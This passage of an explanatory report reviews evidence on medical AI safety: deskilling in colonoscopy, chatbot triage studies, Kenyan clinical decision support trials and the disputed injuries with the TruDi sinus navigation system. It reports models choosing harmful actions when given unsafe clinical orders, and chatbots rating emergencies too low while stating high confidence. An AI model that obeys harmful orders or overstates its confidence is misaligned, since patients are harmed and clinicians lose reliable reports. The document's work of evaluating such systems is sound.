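Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

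| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seemed to have made a lasting gain, but it disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure, because three doctors with low rates did few procedures in the last phase. The AI therefore helped this group while it was on, but they apparently learned little from it.

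This is only moderate evidence against deskilling. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Counting only polyps of at least 5 mm could also hide a loss of skill at finding tiny adenomas. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore be temporary.

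A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues put AI in half of a hospital's examination rooms and tracked adenoma detection for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide some deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that it covered one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

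Together, these studies suggest that a lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors. A temporary loss of attention remains plausible, but a busier clinic could also explain the Polish study's results.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Automation bias can weaken the human check even when the doctor's skill is intact. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this with nine readers, who each assessed 20 brain scans once with AI and once without. They rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the shape of an artery. These were false alarms, whereas studies of attacks have used deliberately manipulated advice.

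The table shows how often readers correctly gave these scans the lowest rating, "unremarkable":

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers could recognise most of the harmless variations on their own but usually stopped trusting that judgement when the AI disagreed. With so few readers, the exact differences between the groups are uncertain.

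In colonoscopy, a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds or leads to an unnecessary removal. A missing mark is more dangerous, because a doctor who expects the AI to point out growths may search less carefully where it marks nothing. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Experience may protect less against missing marks than against false alarms, because a very experienced doctor can look at a marked spot and reject it but can't assess a growth they never look at.

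### When doctor and AI miss the same growths

A hospital can accept an AI system that misses some growths because a doctor is also looking. How much protection this gives depends on whether they miss different ones:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the AI missed)

Suppose the AI misses 100 of every 1,000 adenomas (an invented figure) and the doctor misses 260, as in the studies that examined patients twice. If the doctor's misses are independent of the AI's, the doctor will miss 26% of the AI's 100, so both will miss 26 of the 1,000 adenomas, or 2.6%.

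Now suppose the doctor relies on the AI's marks and searches less carefully elsewhere. The doctor still misses 260 adenomas in total, but these now include 60 of the 100 that the AI misses. The joint miss rate has more than doubled, to 6%, although neither the doctor nor the AI misses more than before. If the doctor looks only where the AI has put a mark, the doctor also misses all 100, and the doctor's search adds no protection.

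The first figure, 2.6%, is too optimistic even for a careful doctor, because flat adenomas are hard for both the doctor and the AI to see, and neither can detect an adenoma that never comes into the camera's view. But the calculation shows why separate tests of the doctor and the AI cannot establish how safe they are together. A trial of the two together measures the joint result, but only for the habits doctors have during the trial. If doctors later rely more on the AI, the joint miss rate can rise without any change in the software, and checks on the AI's output, like those that would have caught the Aberdeen fault, will not detect the increase.

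Loss of skill would matter most when the AI is unavailable. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told Science Media Centre that a cyberattack or a failure of hospital computers could suddenly leave doctors without it. If many hospitals depended on the same system, its failure would leave all their doctors relying on weakened skills at once.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. If AI adds 4 points to a centre's detection rate, as it did in the veterans' study, switching it off for one procedure in ten would lower the centre's average by only 0.4 points. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unaided performance like the Polish one, a centre would need results from roughly 800 procedures before it introduced AI and another 800 done without AI afterwards.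 The Polish doctors averaged only 34 such procedures each after AI was introduced, so a hospital would have to pool many doctors' results and could easily miss a serious decline in one of them.

Trainees are harder to assess, because a doctor who has always worked with AI has no earlier detection rate to compare with. An editorial on the veterans' study warned that AI could become a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until the AI is taken away, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The Norwegian results don't settle whether this happens, because even the less experienced doctors in that study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

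## Language models that give medical advice

A chatbot such as ChatGPT responds to whatever a person types, which makes it much harder to test than software with a single task, like reading mammograms or colonoscopy video. Such chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults asked chatbots for health information at least once a month.

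Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the messages people might type. Someone with a headache can mention or leave out when it began, how bad it is, whether they have a fever or a stiff neck, which medicines they take and what a friend thinks it is. Twenty such details, each either present or absent, make over a million different messages about one headache, not counting differences in wording.

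The same message can also get different answers. A language model writes its reply in pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but users of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, cannot change this setting.

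Girish Nadkarni, a researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, argues in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) that testing of language models has to continue after release because companies keep retraining and updating them. A company can replace the model behind an online chatbot overnight, and a person who asks the same question a month later may not know that a different model is answering.

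### What people got from chatbots in the Oxford study

Bean's team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

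Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta) or Command R+ (Cohere). The fourth group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

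The conversations show where the right answers went missing:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from people leaving out important information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

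The second drop was larger. At most about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition named one themselves. Chatbots typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of all their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

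Some answers were also wrong or inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The difference could have come from the wording or from chance, and one pair of conversations is not enough to tell which.

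The usual tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions from medical exams on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users had succeeded. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, a cheap way to test thousands of conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

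The participants were not ill, though, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. All three models are now old, and newer ones might choose the right course of action more often, since the best of the three did so only 64.7% of the time on its own. But the models already recognised the conditions almost every time when they had the full facts, so more medical knowledge could do little to improve that. A chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might help much more.

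### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested it on 9–11 January, when it ran on the model gpt-5-mini, and published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

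Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran the study, used 30 medical scenarios. Each had one version with symptoms alone and another that added laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. They then varied every version in 16 ways, by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle to getting care, or adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. Half came from scenarios with a single correct answer:

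| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% in the last row became the headline result, but it covers only two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which ChatGPT Health rated too low in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it rated too low in 5 of 32. The researchers separately tested four classic emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. None of those 128 responses was too low. Across all six emergencies, 33 of 192 responses (17%) were too low.

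The 52% and 17% figures both depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so neither is the chance that ChatGPT Health will miss a real emergency. Because the 32 asthma responses describe essentially one patient, they are good evidence that the product handled that patient badly, but little evidence of how it would handle other asthma attacks.

ChatGPT Health did well in emergencies where the danger was obvious and badly in those where the danger depended on how the illness would progress. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in the fuller version of the scenario, blood tests and breathing measurements pointed to approaching respiratory failure. In several responses, ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In at least one response to the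 ketoacidosis scenario, it identified the condition and warned that it could get worse, but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

Extra information sometimes made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of ketoacidosis when given only the symptoms, but it did so in 5 of 16 responses when test results were added. Some of those responses cited normal potassium or kidney results as reassuring. The product also shows a crisis message to some users who mention suicide. In a scenario about a person who had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when laboratory results and vital signs were left out, and in none of the 16 when they were included. Testing only the version without them would not have revealed this failure.

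In the scenarios where two adjacent answers were acceptable, remarks from family or friends also raised the share of responses that shifted, from 3.3% to 13.3%. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, though the margins of error were too wide to rule one out.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates and refines the model, Pulse Today reports. The first point has some merit, because the researchers' prompt demanded a single letter from A to D and told ChatGPT Health to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this format accounts for part of the result. In experiments on other models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect, it found that internal signals for medical concepts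 were active while the model processed the patient's story but inactive when it chose a letter.

An ordinary user would also see the explanation, and some explanations told the patient to get emergency care if symptoms worsened. But in the Oxford study, real people left out facts that the Mount Sinai prompts contained, so free conversation may not always be safer. OpenAI's second point is probably true, and it may mean that the asthma fault is gone. It also means that the good results for stroke and meningitis are out of date, since an update can also remove strengths.

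Asking the chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) tested 15 newer chatbots on 112 psychiatric scenarios. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were and stated high confidence in all of those answers. Because 95.6% of all confidence ratings were high, a user could not have used them to tell good advice from bad.

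### Unsafe instructions and repeated questions

Medical staff use language models too, and a model can do harm by following a bad order. If a senior doctor tells an AI assistant to prepare a drug the patient is allergic to, the assistant may comply even when it has the medical knowledge to recognise the danger.

Another Mount Sinai study, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, tested 20 models on this problem. According to Market Business News, the researchers used 501 synthetic cases and 100 based on a database of real hospital records. For each case, the model had to choose between harmful actions and safe ones, such as checking the order or referring it to someone else. The team varied the wording of the instructions and repeated the questions, which produced more than 10 million answers.

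Without any safety reminder, the models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. A brief reminder to check or escalate unsafe requests lowered this to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. A reduction of about two-fifths is impressive for a few sentences of text, but one answer in ten was still harmful. These figures are averages over many models and conditions, not the error rate of any one product. The mix of models is also unclear. Market Business News describes them as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, but *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, apparently a preprint of the same study, also lists proprietary models.

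The researchers also compared answers across groups of ten runs, each group using the same question and conditions. In 80.4% of the groups, all ten answers fell into the same category. Answers in the other groups varied, and some of those groups included both safe and harmful choices. High consistency doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that chooses the harmful action in all ten runs is also perfectly consistent.

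This variation makes ordinary testing less reliable. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question one time in ten, a tester who asks it once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. A tester who asks ten times still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing it. A hospital that asked the model that question 1,000 times a year would get about 100 harmful answers.

The cases in this study, like the scenarios in the Oxford and ChatGPT Health studies, were prepared in advance, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers say they did not estimate clinical risk in working systems. In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist might stop a dangerous order, or might trust it more because a computer had accepted it.

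### A man who replaced salt with bromide

Doctors have described at least one patient who became seriously ill after consulting a chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid and began to hallucinate, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained about 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of 7.3 mg.

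The man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said he had consulted ChatGPT, and for three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide he bought online. Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and too much of it can cause psychosis. He recovered after treatment and left the hospital three weeks later.

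The evidence that bromide made the man ill is strong, but ChatGPT's role is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. Based on the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible but doesn't establish what he read, since the same question can get different answers. He may have asked about cleaning products, for which bromide can be a reasonable substitute, or ignored a warning. No one can know whether he would have found the same idea through an ordinary search.

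### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health's AI Consult, which advises clinicians and leaves the decisions to them. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. At key points in a visit, AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to a language model. It then shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice, or red for a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

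*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that clinicians with the tool made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for the other group, and treatment errors in about 50%, compared with 57%.

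Installing the software was not enough to achieve this. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference that could have been chance. Clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Some wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. The software was also slow when many people used it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with other people's. After these changes, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 20% of visits.

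The 16% and 13% therefore measure the combined effect of the AI, the coaching and the monitoring. The raters also saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could make care look better than it was. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which is encouraging but inconclusive.

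Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the AI's advice actively caused harm. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study and both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts.

### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients. Their trial, which again used GPT-4o, included 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial had outside funding from the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, although some of the researchers worked for Penda.

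An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw counts showed no decrease. Adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the other. Adjusting for this is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance is weak evidence that the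 tool helps.

The documented quality of care did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had used AI. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the AI cost to run. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Her account does not prove a general benefit, just as the bromide case does not prove general harm, but the AI's contribution is much better documented in her case.

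Treatment failures were so rare that the trial would have had trouble detecting a benefit even if the tool was useful. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Rare harms are just as hard to detect. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the trial to the AI, but by the rule of three, finding no such harm among 4,693 patients means the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. At that rate, roughly 250 people could be harmed across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. This upper limit applies only to the version of GPT-4o that the clinics used.

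Penda's clinicians often disregarded the AI. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings and judged 918 of the AI's responses safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and not at all in 232, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, and some patients probably received worse care as a result. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, but the 2025 study had shown that coaching and comparisons between colleagues could make clinicians act on far more warnings. Such pressure would let more patients benefit from good advice, but clinicians would also have less reason to resist bad advice, because every ignored warning would make their record look worse.

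## Sinus surgery navigation: injuries whose cause is disputed

In 2021, Acclarent, a medical device company, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System for sinus surgery. Surgeons rely on the navigation screen from moment to moment while working a few millimetres from the brain, so a wrong reading can lead to an injury before anyone notices the error. Since the change, the FDA has received reports of at least 10 injuries in operations that used TruDi. Nobody has established whether the machine learning caused any of them.

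### What the surgeon sees

Surgeons usually reach the sinuses through the nostrils, with a thin camera and long instruments. The brain lies just above the sinuses, and the eyes are on either side. The carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, runs along the wall of the sphenoid sinus, deep behind the nose, and the bone between them can be less than a millimetre thick. A navigation system shows the position of the instrument's tip on a scan of the patient's head.

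TruDi uses magnetism to locate the tip of the surgical instrument, according to the FDA's 2023 clearance summary for version 3. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor in the tip, and the software uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. Staff must first match the scan to the patient's head with a probe, a step called registration. A tracker on the forehead then corrects for head movements.

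The accuracy specification allows a root-mean-square error of up to 2 mm, so individual errors can be larger. In a simulated operation the error was 1.2 mm. Where the bone over the artery is less than a millimetre thick, even a system that meets its specification can't reliably show which side of the bone the instrument tip is on.

Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* reproduces Acclarent's announcement of the new functions. TruSeg labels structures on the scan, such as the eyes and brain, and the system alerts the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest path that does not cross bone.

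According to this description, the machine learning interprets the scan, while the magnetic tracking still locates the instrument. A tracking error puts the icon in the wrong place. If the scan is mislabelled, the alert may come too late or not at all, even though the icon is in the right place.

### The Reuters investigation and the lawsuits

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared the reports the FDA received before and after the change. In TruDi's roughly three years on the market before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved TruDi giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, the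 liquid around the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injury to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, surgeon Marc Dean inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, and that an injury to her carotid artery led to a blood clot. According to a fundraising appeal, surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Dean performed the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew" and that she had a stroke the same day.

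Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured. If the software failed to label the artery at all in one patient in five, surgeons could not rely on its alerts. But developers often score labels by how much they overlap with an expert's outline. For an artery 5 mm across, an 80% overlap could mean that the label was about 0.8 mm to one side, which is less than the tracking error TruDi's specification allows.

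Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its owner since 2024, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. Integra also argued that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The reports don't prove the cause, but most of those about injuries contain more than that, because they describe a specific failure, a wrong instrument position.

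### Why the counts give no rate

The reports are in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events. Manufacturers must report when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also report some malfunctions. Hospitals have similar duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The threshold for reporting is low because the reports are meant to give early warning. According to Reuters, the FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they are not enough on their own to assign blame.

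Even if the reports were complete and accurate, the rate per operation could not be calculated, because the number of operations is not public. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years). If surgeons had used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 18,000 a year afterwards (both figures are invented), the rate would have barely changed, from 1.3 reports per 1,000 operations to 1.4. If use had only doubled, the rate would have risen almost fivefold.

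People may also have become more likely to report problems. When Acclarent recalled some TruDi equipment in 2023, it asked customers to report any adverse reactions or quality problems. Lawsuits and news stories can also prompt reports. If use tripled and the share of problems that people reported also tripled, that would explain the whole ninefold rise even if TruDi was as safe as before. But a surgeon who sees that the icon is 3 mm off and stops using the screen may tell nobody, so the true number of malfunctions could be much higher than the number in the database.

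Other navigation systems have similar problems. Between 2018 and 2022 the database received 1,565 reports about sinus navigation systems of all makes, including 427 cases of imprecision and 14 leaks of cerebrospinal fluid. A wrong position or a leak is therefore not enough to show that AI was the cause.

The before-and-after count justifies an investigation, but it is weak evidence that AI made TruDi more dangerous. The companies presumably have sales figures for single-use instruments, which would give a rough number of operations. Comparing operations at the same hospitals with the AI functions on and off would be better still.

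### Tracking, set-up, AI or surgeon

Ralph was initially unsure whether the AI was to blame. Before suing, she asked a Texas court to let her question Acclarent under oath. According to Justice Walker (2024) in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, she wanted to know whether the cause was the surgeon's negligence, a mistake by the people monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the device, particularly its AI. Her lawyer told the court that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the monitoring company had indicated everything seemed to be working.

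Dean's reported surprise fits nearly every explanation. Different evidence would support each of them:

| Possible cause | What would have gone wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI function | A wrong label delayed the alert, or the suggested path ran too close to the artery | The same software version makes the same error on the patient's scan |
| Instrument tracking | The icon was away from the real tip | The same type of instrument and software shows the error in a bench test |
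| Set-up | The scan did not match the head, or the forehead tracker moved | Registration data, or an error shared by every instrument in the operation |
| Surgeon | The screen was right, or the camera view should have prompted a check | Camera video alongside a record of the screen |
| Nerve monitoring | Staff missed a warning or did not pass it on | Recordings of the signals |

Several causes could combine. If tracking and labelling errors each made the artery appear 2 mm farther from the instrument than it was, either error alone might still leave time for an alert, but together they could let the instrument reach the artery before an alert. As with missing marks in colonoscopy, a surgeon who had come to rely on alerts might take the absence of one as a sign of safety.

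RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of an FDA recall record, documents tracking faults in 1,543 TruDi suction instruments that the maker had calibrated incorrectly. The recall began in November 2021, within weeks of the AI launch, and the listed risks include carotid artery damage and cerebrospinal fluid leaks. Someone comparing reports from before and after the launch could easily attribute the effects of these instruments to the AI.

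The second recall began in September 2023. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a software version that showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The agency listed 141 units and attributed the error to a "software design change"; its record does not mention AI. The possible harms again included fluid leaks, as well as damage to the base of the skull.

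On the public evidence, neither recall explains the two strokes. Both operations used balloons, and it is not known whether Dean also used one of the recalled instruments. But the recalls show that TruDi can display a wrong position for reasons unrelated to a learned model. Most of the injury reports also describe wrong positions, so ordinary tracking faults seem at least as likely as the AI to be the cause in many of those cases.

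Even then, the AI project could still be at fault. Adding AI functions meant changing the software around them, which can break something that used to work. One of the lawsuits claims that TruDi was arguably safer before Acclarent changed the software to incorporate AI. That could be true even if the model labeled everything correctly.

It is not public whether TruSeg had labelled the carotid artery at all in these patients. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023, after both operations, and its summary lists manual editing of the labels as an addition in that version. This suggests that surgeons using earlier versions could not correct a wrong label by hand.

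The same surgeon performed both operations, which could point to his technique or to something about the equipment or set-up he used. But he was a paid consultant to Acclarent and may have used TruDi far more often than most surgeons, which would make him more likely to encounter a rare fault. Reuters reported that his consulting fees came to more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. We cannot tell from two cases which explanation is right without knowing how many operations he and other surgeons performed.

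### Therac-25: a fault that investigators could name

Investigators eventually learned much more about the causes of an earlier series of medical accidents. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed account in 1993.

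The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam ran without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change the operator made during that time. The screen then showed the correct treatment while the machine was still partly set up for X-rays. Only operators who had learned to type quickly through practice could trigger the problem.

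The older Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but it also had hardware interlocks, independent devices that physically prevented the beam from running in an unsafe state. The fault blew fuses on the Therac-20 but caused no known overdoses. AECL had left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

AECL could not reproduce the Tyler overdose at first. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the same error message at will, and they found that it depended on typing speed. Investigators could then identify the part of the program responsible, explain why it failed only sometimes, and test whether a correction worked.

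AECL had also been unable to reproduce an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the year before, but in that case it settled on a plausible cause, a faulty switch. It redesigned the part and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. The last came from a different software fault, in which a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped a safety check. The TruDi dispute carries the same risk of accepting a plausible cause without proof, since the AI and the surgeon are both plausible causes and nobody has publicly reproduced either of the alleged failures.

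Investigators could still name a fault in a learned model in much the same sense as at Tyler, even though it has no faulty line of code. They would start by running the same software version, with the same settings, on the patient's scan and comparing the label with specialists' outline. An image-labelling model normally gives the same output for the same scan, so this should be easier than repeating a chatbot conversation.

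Suppose investigators found that the model had placed the artery wall 3 mm from its true position. They would still have to show that the error mattered, for instance that the alert would have sounded before the injury if the label had been correct. They would also need to find out what conditions produce the error. If they proposed that the model misplaces the artery when the bone over it is missing, and this correctly predicted which new scans the model would get wrong, they would have identified a fault. The manufacturer could then add such scans to the training data and check whether the error had gone. If the investigators did not know when the error occurs, they could not tell from one bad output how many other patients were at risk.

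By this standard, the Aberdeen researchers identified only what triggered their fault, the scanner upgrade. With TruDi, even the first step may be difficult. The hospital probably still has the scans, but the instrument's displayed position also depended on the registration and the magnetic readings during the operation. According to the FDA's comparison, version 2 could not archive patient data, a feature introduced in version 3. The system may therefore have kept no record of what Dean saw.

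### Reports and recalls across AI devices

The database contains reports about many AI devices besides TruDi. Reuters used the FDA's list of 1,357 authorised AI devices, which ran to September 2025 and was about twice as long as at the end of 2022. The list has grown since, and the FDA says it is not comprehensive. Between 2021 and October 2025, the agency received at least 1,401 reports about devices on the list. At least 115 of these, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

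That 8% is not the share of problems that AI caused, because it includes ordinary software faults and may miss cases where the person reporting didn't know a model was involved. A nurse who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen will probably report a wrong position, whatever the cause.

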